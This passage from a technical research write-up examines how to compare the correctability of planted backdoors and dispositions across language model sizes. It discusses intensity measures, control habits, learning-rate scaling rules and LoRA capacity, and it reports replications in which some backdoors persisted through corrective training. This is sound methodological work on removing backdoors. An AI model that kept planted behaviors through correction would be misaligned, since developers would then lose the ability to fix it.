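| Truly equal push | 3 | 12.5% | 3 | 35% |
| Equal fall in loss, partly due to the behavior | 3 | 12.5% | 4 | 25% |
| Equal fall in loss, entirely due to the behavior | 3 | 12.5% | 6 | 12.5% |

Matching can also make one model look more resistant than another when both are equally easy to correct. Suppose each unit of training halves the behavior in both models, but the large one learns the format faster, so its loss falls by 0.15 nats per unit and the small one's by 0.1. If the target is a drop of 0.3 nats, the large model reaches it after two units and keeps 25 percent of the behavior, while the small one reaches it after three and keeps 12.5 percent.

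KL has the same weakness if a resistant model's answers shift less for each unit of training. Resistance affects weight change less. Adam, the optimizer in Shiromani's runs, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the distance depends mostly on the settings. But this also makes weight change little better than the settings as a measure of intensity. Measures closer to the behavior better reflect what training did, but resistance is also more likely to affect them.

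### A harmless habit as a control

One way to reduce this problem is to plant a second, harmless behavior in every model, such as ending an answer with the word "lantern" whenever the prompt mentions a city. The researcher plants it the same way as the backdoor and trains it away with the same recipe, then uses how fast it disappears to measure how strongly the recipe affects each model.

If each step delivers *k* units, and the backdoor and the control habit need *h*_b and *h*_c units per halving, then the numbers of steps per halving are *s*_b = *h*_b/*k* and *s*_c = *h*_c/*k*. Dividing one by the other removes *k*:

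$$\frac{s_b}{s_c} = \frac{h_b}{h_c}$$

Suppose training halves the habit every 10 steps in the small model and every 25 in the large one, and halves the backdoor every 20 steps in the small model and every 100 in the large one. The backdoor takes five times as long to remove from the large model. The habit takes 2.5 times as long, so less intense training could explain a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of two is specific to the backdoor.

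This partly avoids overadjustment because the backdoor's own resistance doesn't slow the removal of an unrelated habit. But everything a larger model has learned may be harder to remove. In that case the habit would also be slow to disappear, and dividing by it would cancel a real difference in resistance. The method can show that a backdoor is unusually hard to remove from a large model, but not whether planted behaviors in general are.

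It also assumes that the habit is equally well established at every size, and that the training reaches the habit and the backdoor in the same way. If the corrective data leaves out the backdoor's trigger, it should leave out the habit's cue too. The two corrections also mustn't interfere with each other, as Canale's did when training on truthfulness also reduced risky dispositions. Using separate copies of each model for the habit and the backdoor would prevent this but require more runs.

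No published comparison of model sizes seems to include such a control, so nobody knows how well these assumptions hold. Planting several different habits would help test them. If all the habits take between 2.3 and 2.7 times as long to remove from the large model, a weaker push on the large model is a plausible explanation. If the factors range from 1.2 to 6, no single number describes the push, so correcting for one wouldn't be justified.

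### Reporting the whole curve

The researcher can compare the models at several levels of intensity instead of choosing one. Drug trials often test several doses and plot the response to each, and a correctability experiment can similarly plot how much of the behavior remains against measured intensity. This is useful because the models' ranking can change with intensity, as in this invented example.

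| KL on ordinary prompts | What remains in the small model | What remains in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 15% | 32% |

Matching the models at a KL of 0.02 would make the large one look easier to correct, while matching them at 0.10 would make it look harder. The full curve shows that the large model improves quickly at first but keeps some failures that are hard to remove. It also shows when every model has reached zero, as in hoeksemaa's replication, and the comparison is no longer informative.

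Researchers can also use curves to test the measure itself, by correcting one model at several learning rates and plotting all the runs together. If KL is a good summary of intensity, runs with the same KL should have about the same amount of behavior left, whatever their learning rate. Gao and colleagues varied a penalty that holds the model near its starting point, and found that the true quality of the answers depended only on the KL reached. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier, runs trained on two different sets of labels and runs trained with reinforcement learning all followed one curve. A measure that fails this test within a single model is a poor basis for comparing two models. Passing the test doesn't rule out overadjustment, because a measure can be consistent within each model and still mean different things at different sizes.

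Plotting the same runs against several measures therefore helps. If the large model retains more of the behavior at equal weight change, KL, improvement in loss and removal of a control habit, resistance is the likely explanation. If which model retains more depends on the measure, the size trend does too. Burden can also mean the number of failures that a fixed search finds or the ability a model loses on the way to the target, and Canale treats these as complementary estimates whose disagreements are informative. Lost ability would also make a useful horizontal axis here, since it shows a developer how much ability the model loses with each further reduction in the behavior.

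The extra points needn't take much extra compute, because the researcher can save copies of the model during a run and test each one. This works best with a constant learning rate, which Canale used. Many recipes lower the rate toward the end, and a copy saved halfway through such a run isn't equivalent to a finished run of half the length.

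## Whether one learning rate gives the same push at every size

Canale corrected every model at a learning rate of 0.0001, which may not have pushed equally hard on all of them. A short calculation suggests that in full fine-tuning, the same rate moves a wider model further, but measurements on released models only partly support this.

### Why a wider model moves further

A layer in a language model takes a list of *n* numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*. Each output is a sum over all the inputs:

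$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j$$

During training, the program computes a gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. For this layer the gradient is *g*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, where *g*ᵢ is how fast the loss changes with the output *z*ᵢ. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam first divides by the gradient's typical size, so, as *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains, the size of each update follows the learning rate *η* and not the gradient. If we simplify Adam by keeping only the sign of the gradient, one step changes the weights by

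$$\Delta W_{ij} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j)$$

and the output by

$$\Delta z_i = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j| = -\eta\,n\,\overline{|x|}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

where the bar means an average. Every weight moved in the direction that suits this input, so the *n* small changes add up instead of canceling. If the average size of the inputs is 1 and the learning rate is 0.0001, one step changes each output by about 0.10 at a width of 1,024 and by about 0.82 at a width of 8,192. For the change to be equal at every width, the learning rate has to be proportional to 1/*n*.

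The calculation applies to an input the model has just trained on. The changes still mostly add up for a similar input, but many of them cancel for an unrelated one, where the total grows only with the square root of *n*. The extra push on a wide model may therefore be smaller on prompts unlike the corrective data.

### Standard and maximal-update parameterization

A parameterization is a rule for how the spread of each layer's initial weights, any fixed multiplier on those weights, and the learning rate change with width. The standard parameterization makes the initial weights smaller in wider networks so that the outputs start at a reasonable size, but it keeps the learning rate the same. The maximal-update parameterization, or μP, is also designed to make each training step change the network's internal values by the same amount at every width. With Adam, this means dividing the learning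 rate by the width *n*, as *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) sets out. μP also starts the final layer with smaller weights than the standard parameterization.

In small pretraining runs reported in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the best learning rate under the standard parameterization fell from 0.003 at a width of 256 to 0.001 in wider networks. Reusing 0.003 in the wider networks raised the loss by 1.1 to 8.7 percent, depending on the architecture. Under μP, which scales a base rate by width, the best base rate was the same for the 256-wide and wider networks.

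μP has limits even in pretraining. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), it helps mainly in the early part of training unless the researcher also adjusts the weight decay. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives a way to scale both together. The best rate also shifts when a run gets more steps, as *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found.

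A correctability experiment begins after all these choices have been made. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, point out that nobody can change the width of a released model to run a search on a narrower version that takes less compute. The μP rules also assume a network that starts from random weights, whereas a released model's weights come from a pretraining run that outsiders can't observe. The 1/*n* rule is therefore still a hypothesis to test on released models.

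### Depth and rounding

Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider. A language model is a stack of similar blocks. Chen and colleagues trained only the last *k* blocks of models with 1B to 7B parameters, varying *k* and using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The best learning rate fell roughly as 1/*k* when training kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, and roughly as 1/√*k* when it stored only 16-bit weights.

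This is because each block contributes about equally to the fall in loss. With 32-bit weights, one step therefore lowers the loss by an amount proportional to *kη*, and keeping that amount constant requires a rate proportional to 1/*k*. With 16-bit weights, rounding erases many of the small changes, as it did in Shiromani's runs, and the fraction that survives is proportional to *η*. The fall in loss is then proportional to *kη*², so the rate must be proportional to 1/√*k* to keep it constant. Halving a low learning rate in 16-bit training can therefore cut the progress per step to a quarter.

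For one 6.7B model with 32 blocks, these rules gave a best learning rate of about 0.0000076 with 32-bit weights and 0.000061 with 16-bit weights, an eightfold difference.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of trained blocks within a model, so their results don't establish how the best rate differs between shallow and deep models. If the width and depth rules could be multiplied together, the best 32-bit rate for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B would be a quarter of the rate for Llama-3.2-1B, which has half the width and half the blocks. The measurements below show a much smaller reduction.

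### Why LoRA follows a different rule

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

*A* turns the layer's *n* inputs into *r* numbers, where *r* is the rank, and *B* turns those *r* numbers into *n* outputs. The multiplier *s* is a fixed setting. One matrix starts with random values and the other with zeros, so the correction has no effect at first.

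Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, used the same sign-only version of Adam to derive how LoRA's effect depends on width. In the usual setup, *B* starts at zero, so changing *A* has no effect at first and only *B* changes in the first step. Each entry of *B* moves by *η* and multiplies numbers from *A* whose size doesn't depend on *n*, so the output changes by about *sηr* at any width.

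After that, changes to *A* matter too. As in full fine-tuning, *n* small changes add up, and the numbers coming out of *A* shift by about *ηn*. They then pass through *B*, whose entries are themselves about *η* in size. The change in output at each step is therefore of the order of

$$\max\left(s\eta r,\; s\eta^2 r n\right)$$

A common choice is to make *s* proportional to 1/*r*. The expression then reduces to the larger of *η* and *η*²*n*, which stays constant across widths if the learning rate is proportional to 1/√*n*.

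If *A* starts at zero instead, training updates *A* first, and the output changes by about *sηn* from the beginning. With a constant multiplier, the learning rate has to be proportional to 1/*n*, as in full fine-tuning.

| What the researcher trains | Best rate in theory | Change when the width quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1/*n* | Falls to a quarter |
| LoRA, *B* starts at zero, *s* proportional to 1/*r* | 1/√*n* | Falls to a half |
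| LoRA, *B* starts at zero, *s* constant | 1/√(*nr*) | Falls to a half, or to a quarter if the rank quadruples too |
| LoRA, *A* starts at zero, *s* constant | 1/*n* | Falls to a quarter |

The derivation covers a single trained layer, a single example and a small, fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues tried many learning rates at several ranks on each model, and the results matched the rank predictions well. When *A* started at zero, the best LoRA rate also matched the best rate for full fine-tuning in most of the models. But they didn't compare a series of widths within one model family, so the width predictions have had much less direct testing.

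The multiplier matters as much as the starting values. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports runs that started from the best full fine-tuning learning rate, 0.00002, and then raised either the learning rate or the multiplier. Raising the multiplier gave more stable training, and the paper concludes that LoRA needs high learning rates only because people set the multiplier too low. If a paper reports a LoRA learning rate without the multiplier and the starting values, readers can't tell how hard training pushed the model.

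### The Thinking Machines formula

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, reports the best-known measurements. The company trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers, at many learning rates, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Each run kept its rate constant throughout. The company then fitted a formula for the best rate:

$$\eta^{*} = \eta_{\text{base}}\cdot M\cdot\left(\frac{2000}{n}\right)^{p}$$

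*M* is 1 for full fine-tuning, and *p* is the exponent for the model family. The fitted constants are those whose predicted learning rates would give the lowest total loss across the 14 models. This method avoids relying on the single best rate in each set of runs, which can be best by luck.

Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* uses a base rate of 0.00005, an *M* of 10 for LoRA, and an exponent of 0.781 for Llama and 0.0775 for Qwen. These constants give the following LoRA rates.

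| Family | Width | Recommended LoRA rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2,048 | 0.00049 |
| Llama | 4,096 | 0.00029 |
| Llama | 8,192 | 0.00017 |
| Qwen | 1,024 | 0.00053 |
| Qwen | 5,120 | 0.00046 |

The Llama rate falls by a factor of almost three when the width quadruples. The Qwen rate is only about 13 percent higher at width 1,024 than at width 5,120. Thinking Machines reports that these rates gave a loss within 0.5 percent of the best found by exhaustive search.

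The two families have very different exponents, so width can't be the whole explanation. The models' design or pretraining must matter too. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possibility. In classical theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. Lee and colleagues compared versions of LoRA with different starting values and found that those with sharper curvature did need lower rates. If curvature rises with width in Llama models but hardly at all in Qwen models, that would explain the difference in exponents, although nobody seems to have checked this.

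The formula also conflicts with the theory about LoRA. Thinking Machines allowed LoRA to have a different exponent from full fine-tuning, but the best fit had no difference, and the measured ratio of LoRA's learning rate to full fine-tuning's was about 10 everywhere. In theory, that ratio should double when the width quadruples. An earlier argument in *LoRA Without Regret* suggested an even steeper rise, from 32 at a width of 2,048 to 128 at 8,192.

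*LoRA Training Dynamics* (Goel, 2025) offers an explanation for why the ratio is constant, though not for why it is 10. The steeper predictions assume that the random directions in *A* stay unrelated to the gradient, so they capture less of it in a wider model. But Goel shows that in a simplified version of training, each step turns *A* toward the gradient's strongest direction. In runs on Llama-3.2-1B, *A* lined up with that direction within a few steps. Once *A* is aligned, width no longer puts LoRA at a disadvantage.

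### A study that found no change with size

Across nine Qwen3 and Llama models from 0.6B to 32B, O'Neill and colleagues found the same best LoRA learning rate, 0.001. The fitted exponent for LoRA was indistinguishable from zero. Using 0.001 everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately. For full fine-tuning, the best rate was near 0.00003.

Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples from one of four business tasks, using rank-64 LoRA. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it smoothly from a peak toward zero.

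For Qwen, this nearly agrees with Thinking Machines, whose formula also gives almost the same rate at every model size. The recommended rates differ by a factor of two, but the schedules can explain that. A cosine schedule averages about half its peak, so a peak of 0.001 is comparable to a constant rate of 0.0005. O'Neill and colleagues also repeated some Qwen3-8B runs at a constant rate. At 0.001, the constant-rate runs ended with a higher loss than the cosine runs in all six comparisons, and at 0.0003 the losses were about equal.

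The range and spacing of the tests may explain the seemingly serious disagreement for Llama. O'Neill and colleagues tried five LoRA rates, each roughly three times the one before. Their Llama models ran from 1B (width 2,048) to 8B (width 4,096), and over that range the Thinking Machines formula lowers the rate only 1.7-fold. The formula's rates, doubled to allow for the cosine schedule, are about 0.001 at 1B and 0.0006 at 8B. Of the rates tested, 0.001 is the nearest to both, so the study could have found the same best rate at every size even if the formula were exactly right. A 70B Llama model, with a width of 8,192, would be a better test because the doubled formula gives it a rate of about 0.0003.

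The trend could be even stronger for full fine-tuning. The 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from 0 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0 to 0.97 for Llama, and each interval includes Thinking Machines' value for that model family. The Llama interval almost includes the theoretical value of 1.

The failed runs also suggest that a learning rate's effect depends on model size. At the highest LoRA rate, 0.003, Llama-3.1-8B ended worse than its untrained version in all 16 runs. Another 24 runs at that rate improved on the untrained model but finished well above their lowest loss, mostly in the larger models. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to larger models having lower best rates, which puts 0.003 further above them. This seems to conflict with their finding of a flat optimum, but they could both be true if the best rate falls by less than the gap between the rates they tested.

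Across the four tasks, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 as the training examples got longer. Changing the corrective data could shift the best rate as much as doubling the width of a Llama model would.

Preference training shows a less regular pattern. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B with DPO and scored their conversation quality. The best learning rate rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell through 14B. They also ranked nine combinations of settings at every size. The rankings were similar within the two smallest models and within the three largest, but tended to reverse between the two groups. The best settings for the 1.7B model were the worst of the nine for the 4B model. Each combination had only one training seed, so some of these reversals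 may be noise.

### The rates that developers use

Published training recipes often lower the learning rate for larger models, but by very different amounts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the rates DeepSeek used to train Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model. *Better, Faster* (2026) and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describe smaller experiments with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

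| Recipe | Rate for smaller models | Rate for larger models | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, Qwen | 0.0001 (1.5B) | 0.00006 (32B) | 1.7-fold |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, Llama | 0.00005 (8B) | 0.00002 (70B) | 2.5-fold |
| *Better, Faster*, supervised | 0.00001 (below 7B) | 0.000002 (7B and 8B) | 5-fold |
| *Better, Faster*, DPO | 0.000001 (1.5B and 3B) | 0.0000002 (7B and 8B) | 5-fold |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat*, supervised | 0.00002 (about 2B and 3B) | 0.00002 (7B) | None |
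| *Random Is Hard to Beat*, online DPO | 0.00005 (about 2B and 3B) | 0.00001 (7B) | 5-fold |

DeepSeek's learning rates for the 7B and 14B Qwen models, 0.00008 and 0.00007, lie between the two Qwen rates in the table. The reduction for Qwen is larger than the Thinking Machines formula would give (1.1-fold) but smaller than a 1/*n* rule would give (3.3-fold). The reduction for Llama is larger than either the formula (1.7-fold) or the 1/*n* rule (2-fold) would give, though the 70B model had already been trained as an assistant and the 8B model hadn't.

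The fivefold reductions are much harder to justify by width. Between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a 1/*n* rule would reduce the learning rate 1.75-fold, and the Thinking Machines formula would reduce it by only 4 percent. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used a lower DPO rate on the 7B model as a precaution to keep training stable, and those runs also used longer sequences and a different judge. The precaution is reasonable when the aim is a good model, but it could make the larger model look resistant in a comparison of sizes.

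### Which way the bias runs

A simple measure of relative push is a model's learning rate divided by the best rate for that model. If the best rate is proportional to *n*<sup>−*p*</sup>, where *n* is the model's width, a shared rate gives a relative push proportional to *n*<sup>*p*</sup>. So whenever the best rate falls with width, a shared rate pushes wider models harder. This holds whether the researcher found the rate on a small model or chose it to suit the largest one, but that choice determines which models end up far from their best rate.

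Suppose a researcher tunes LoRA on a Llama model of width 2,048 and uses the resulting learning rate, 0.00049, on one of width 8,192. By the Thinking Machines formula, that rate is almost three times the best rate for the wider model. If training stays stable, the wider model gets an extra push and looks easier to correct than it is. If training becomes unstable, as it did for O'Neill and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B at three times its best rate, the model loses too much ability, fails the capability guard and looks impossible to correct. The mistake can therefore bias the result in either direction, and the capability scores help show which has happened.

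Suppose the researcher uses a rate of 0.00017 for every model so that the largest one trains stably. That is the best rate for the wide model but only about a third of the best rate for the narrow one, so the narrow model looks harder to correct. In Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiation experiment, raising a low shared rate likewise helped the smaller model much more than the larger one.

Lowering the learning rate for larger models can remove the bias only if the reduction matches the fall in the best rate. If the reduction is too small, the larger model still gets a stronger relative push, while too large a reduction makes it look resistant. With a fivefold reduction between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the larger model would get about a third of the smaller one's relative push under a 1/*n* rule, and about a fifth under the Thinking Machines formula. Under DeepSeek's reduction for Qwen, the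 direction of the bias depends on which rule is right.

| How the researcher sets the rate | Relative push on the larger model | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the small model, training stays stable | Too strong | Larger model looks easier to correct |
| Tuned on the small model, training becomes unstable | Destructive | Larger model fails the capability guard |
| Kept low for the largest model | About right, but too weak on the small model | Smaller model looks harder to correct |
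| Lowered by more than the best rate falls | Too weak | Larger model looks resistant |
| Lowered by less than the best rate falls | Too strong | Larger model looks easier to correct |

This also applies to planting. A shared planting rate may establish a backdoor more firmly in a wider model, making it harder to remove. In the Qwen2.5 runs that followed the Llama replication, the team used one rate for both planting and correction, so the two biases would have worked against each other.

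### What this implies for Canale and for the Llama replication

The widths of the Qwen2.5 models allow a rough estimate of the bias in Canale's experiment. Width grows from 896 at 0.5B to 8,192 at 72B, or about as the number of parameters *N* to the power 0.44. In the earlier formula for the compute exponent, *κ* described how the push from each example changes with *N*, and *ρ* described how resistance changes with *N*. If intensity is proportional to the relative push, *κ* is about 0.44*p*. For dispositions, where *ρ* − *κ* was −0.52, the possible exponents give these results.

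| Assumed exponent *p* | *κ* | *ρ* | *ρ* if intensity grows faster than the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0775 (Thinking Machines, Qwen) | 0.03 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 (theory for the usual LoRA setup) | 0.22 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.781 (Thinking Machines, Llama) | 0.35 | −0.17 | 0.21 |

A negative *ρ* means that larger models are less resistant. The last column accounts for the finding that tripling the learning rate cut the steps needed in the 70B Llama models more than tenfold. That would make intensity grow at least as fast as the learning rate raised to the power 2.1.

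The first row is the most relevant because Canale's models are from the Qwen family. Under its assumption, the shared rate explains almost none of the advantage that larger models showed on dispositions. The second row calls for caution, since a purely theoretical exponent combined with the steeper response would explain nearly all of that advantage. The estimate also doesn't account for Canale's wide interval for the exponent or the possibility that the smallest models drove the trend.

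For every model, Canale's learning rate was about a fifth of what the Thinking Machines formula recommends. The gap is probably larger for runs of under about 100 steps, because Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence that LoRA needs about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate in runs that short. This makes it less likely that the smallest models lost ability because the learning rate was too high for them, but doesn't rule it out. The formula gives the rate that best fits the training task, and a lower rate might still harm a model's other abilities.

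In the Llama replication, the 8B model's LoRA learning rate was 3.5 times the formula's recommendation. The 70B model's rate was 3.0 times its own recommendation with normal answers and 1.8 times with pirate answers. By this measure the 8B model received the stronger push in both cases, yet it kept more of its backdoor. This strengthens the case that the smaller model really resisted the training, though early damage from the high rate could also explain the result.

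### Why the best rate for a task may be wrong for a correction

All of these formulas aim for the lowest loss on the training task. A researcher who wants to remove a behavior needs to know how that behavior responds to the learning rate, and rates that give nearly the same loss can affect it very differently. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, a single LoRA learning rate worked almost as well in every case as tuning each one separately, whereas the backdoors in the 70B Llama models were very sensitive to the rate.

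Mahadik and colleagues tested whether loss is a good guide for choosing DPO settings. At each model size, they picked the settings with the lowest loss on held-out data, then placed them on a scale where 0 is the best choice for conversation quality and 1 is the worst. The average was 0.62, and at 0.6B the settings with the lowest loss were the worst of all. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better grades in supervised fine-tuning, so the problem may be specific to preference training.

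The best settings also depended on the data. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced the preference dataset, the settings that had been best overall at 8B and 14B became the worst of the nine. At 0.6B, the same settings were best with both datasets. A rule for adjusting the learning rate by size could therefore work for one set of corrective examples and fail for another.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, which matters because Anthropic used it when measuring the size trend in *Sleeper Agents*. Thinking Machines found that the tenfold learning-rate ratio between LoRA and full fine-tuning also holds in reinforcement learning, but its formula for width comes only from supervised training. Chen and colleagues found reinforcement learning more sensitive to the learning rate. Rates that were too low or too high both led to much lower rewards in their reinforcement learning runs, whereas a rate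 that is too low mostly just slows supervised training.

Using a single learning rate can make comparisons between training methods misleading. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned the rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-0.6B, the best results of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, although some methods needed rates ten times as high as others. Many of the published improvements may have come from a rate that happened to suit the new method. Models of different sizes could also need different rates, but fewer people have checked this.

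### Finding a rate for each size

Searching for a rate at each size can take less compute than a full set of runs. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen and colleagues trained several copies of a model's last block at once, each at a different rate, then used the rule for *k* to scale the best rate up to the whole model. For a 6.7B model, trying five rates this way took about half as many GPU hours as one full training run. The method finds the rate with the lowest training loss, so it can supply the reference rate for each model but not the multiple of that rate that best removes a behavior.

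A researcher can compare candidate learning rates in short trial runs, measuring the behavior itself. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of DPO settings after about 30 percent of training with the final ranking, using an average over all their tests. The rank correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90 for models up to 4B, but fell to 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. Stopping every trial at the same early point would therefore make the choice of settings less reliable for the larger models, so a researcher should run trials of those models longer or train them to the end with more of the candidate rates.

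## Whether LoRA weakens correction in larger models

Researchers who include large models often use LoRA, and Canale used it at every model size. If LoRA trains large models less thoroughly than small ones, part of the large models' apparent resistance to correction could come from LoRA.

In the LoRA formula, the multiplier on *BA* is usually a fixed setting *α* divided by the rank *r*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

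A typical *α* is 16 or 32 (this is unrelated to Canale's compute exponent, which uses the same letter). If *W* is square with width *n*, it has *n*² parameters. *A* has *r* rows of *n* numbers and *B* has *n* rows of *r* numbers, so the correction has 2*nr* parameters, which is 2*r*/*n* times as many as *W*.

| Width | Parameters in the matrix | Parameters in a rank-16 correction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
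| 1,024 | 1.0 million | 33,000 | 3.1% |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,000 | 0.8% |
| 8,192 | 67.1 million | 262,000 | 0.4% |

At a fixed LoRA rank, doubling a model's width halves the share of parameters that LoRA trains but doubles their number. Whether a wider model gets weaker training depends on whether the share or the number matters.

### Whether the correction can hold enough

Thinking Machines argues that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has enough capacity to store the information in the training data. Earlier research on synthetic data found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. A typical text dataset contains at most about one bit per token, judging by a model's loss on its first pass through the data.

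By this estimate, a typical correction needs very little capacity. If He and colleagues' 1,000 worked answers averaged 300 tokens each, they would contain at most about 300,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, enough to store about 6 million bits. A larger model would have even more spare capacity at the same rank, because the number of LoRA parameters grows with the model's width while the dataset stays the same size.

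Thinking Machines tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets, searching for the best learning rate at each rank. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at about the same pace. Low-rank runs kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept improving after that, but by less with each step.

Rank has little effect in a short training run. The product *BA* is a sum of *r* rank-one matrices, and with *α* fixed, the multiplier *α*/*r* turns that sum into an average. Each matrix has the same expected first update, so the average has the same expected first update at any rank. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves so similar across ranks that it suspected a bug was making the program ignore the rank setting.

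The choice of layers mattered more. A language model has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. LoRA on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLP layers alone, with about the same number of trained parameters (0.25 billion for attention at rank 256, 0.24 billion for MLP at rank 128). Adapting both did no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. A researcher who adapted all layers in the small models but only the attention layers in the largest one, to save memory, would therefore weaken the largest model's correction.

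Large batches can also make LoRA perform worse than full fine-tuning. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss rose more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. At a batch size of 32, which Canale used, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank during training.

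In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Their method gives the model about one bit of information per answer, because the only feedback is a single score at the end. About 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each therefore provide about 320,000 bits, far less than rank-1 LoRA can store. These experiments used 8B models, so they don't show whether the result changes with model size, but they make it unlikely that low rank alone would make a larger model look resistant to correction under this kind of training.

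### How large the gap is from 0.6B to 32B

O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at more model sizes than anyone else in this literature. They matched the runs by model, task and batch size, and used the best learning rate they had tried for each method. Full fine-tuning had the lower loss in all 72 comparisons, so LoRA seems to have a real disadvantage. But it is small, since LoRA achieved a median 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement. For Qwen3, that figure didn't fall as models grew.

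| Qwen3 model | Share of parameters that LoRA trained | Share of full fine-tuning's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 12.6% | 97% |
| 1.7B | 8.6% | 99% |
| 4B | 6.5% | 99% |
| 8B | 4.8% | 98% |
| 14B | 3.8% | 99% |
| 32B | 3.1% | 99% |

LoRA kept pace even as the share of parameters it trained fell to a quarter of its starting value. This is the best evidence that a shrinking share doesn't by itself mean weaker training.

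These runs used rank 64, which is about where the benefit of a higher rank leveled off in separate tests on the 4B and 8B models. Compared with rank 64, the loss was 0.003 to 0.006 nats higher at rank 16, Canale's setting, and 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8. Doubling the rank to 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

The capacity argument doesn't explain why rank 8 did worse. One of the two tasks had only about 1.1 million training tokens, and a rank-8 correction to the 4B model has at least 20 million parameters. That is ample capacity by the two-bit estimate, but the estimate describes what a network can store after very long training, not how fast it learns. The learning rate could also be responsible, since O'Neill and colleagues kept it at 0.001 for every rank.

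O'Neill and colleagues also report that loss falls more steeply with model size under full fine-tuning, which might suggest that LoRA falls behind in large models. For this analysis they used one default learning rate per method at every size and fitted the curve

$$L(N) = L_\infty + cN^{-q}$$

where *L*∞ is the lowest loss the curve approaches. The exponent *q* was 0.31 to 0.40 for LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning, with wide, overlapping intervals. Much of the difference comes from the shared learning rate. When they refitted the curves with the best rate for each model, full fine-tuning's exponent on one task dropped from 0.51 to 0.33, the same as LoRA's. On another it dropped from 0.40 to 0.34, against 0.32 for LoRA. Only one of the four tasks still showed a clear difference.

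The gap between the methods is tiny. At the default rates, the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6B to 0.003 at 32B. O'Neill and colleagues define the gap as full fine-tuning's loss minus LoRA's. Taken literally, this means LoRA was slightly ahead at these rates and full fine-tuning was catching up, which fits the steeper curve. Whichever method was ahead, the gap changed by only 0.005 nats over a fiftyfold range of sizes, or about half a percent in the typical probability of a token. Even in a 235B model, the two methods ended within 0.016 nats of each other.

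In AI-graded tests of O'Neill and colleagues' 8B models, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the trained tasks, even though full fine-tuning reached a lower loss. But a backdoor can respond very differently from ordinary task loss, so a correctability experiment still needs its own comparison of the two methods.

### Reusing a full fine-tuning rate

The learning rate can cause a much larger error. O'Neill and colleagues' best LoRA rate was about 33 times their best full fine-tuning rate, while Thinking Machines measured a ratio of 10. But O'Neill and colleagues tested such widely spaced rates that the true ratio in their experiments could be anywhere from about 11 to 100, and the low end of that range is close to Thinking Machines' figure.

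Someone who takes a good full fine-tuning rate, such as 0.00005, and uses it for LoRA is therefore training at a tenth of the best LoRA rate or less. O'Neill and colleagues' runs suggest that this undertrains the model. At a LoRA rate of 0.0001, a tenth of their best, holding the rate constant gave a lower loss in all six comparisons than letting it decline toward zero, which suggests that moving the weights further helped.

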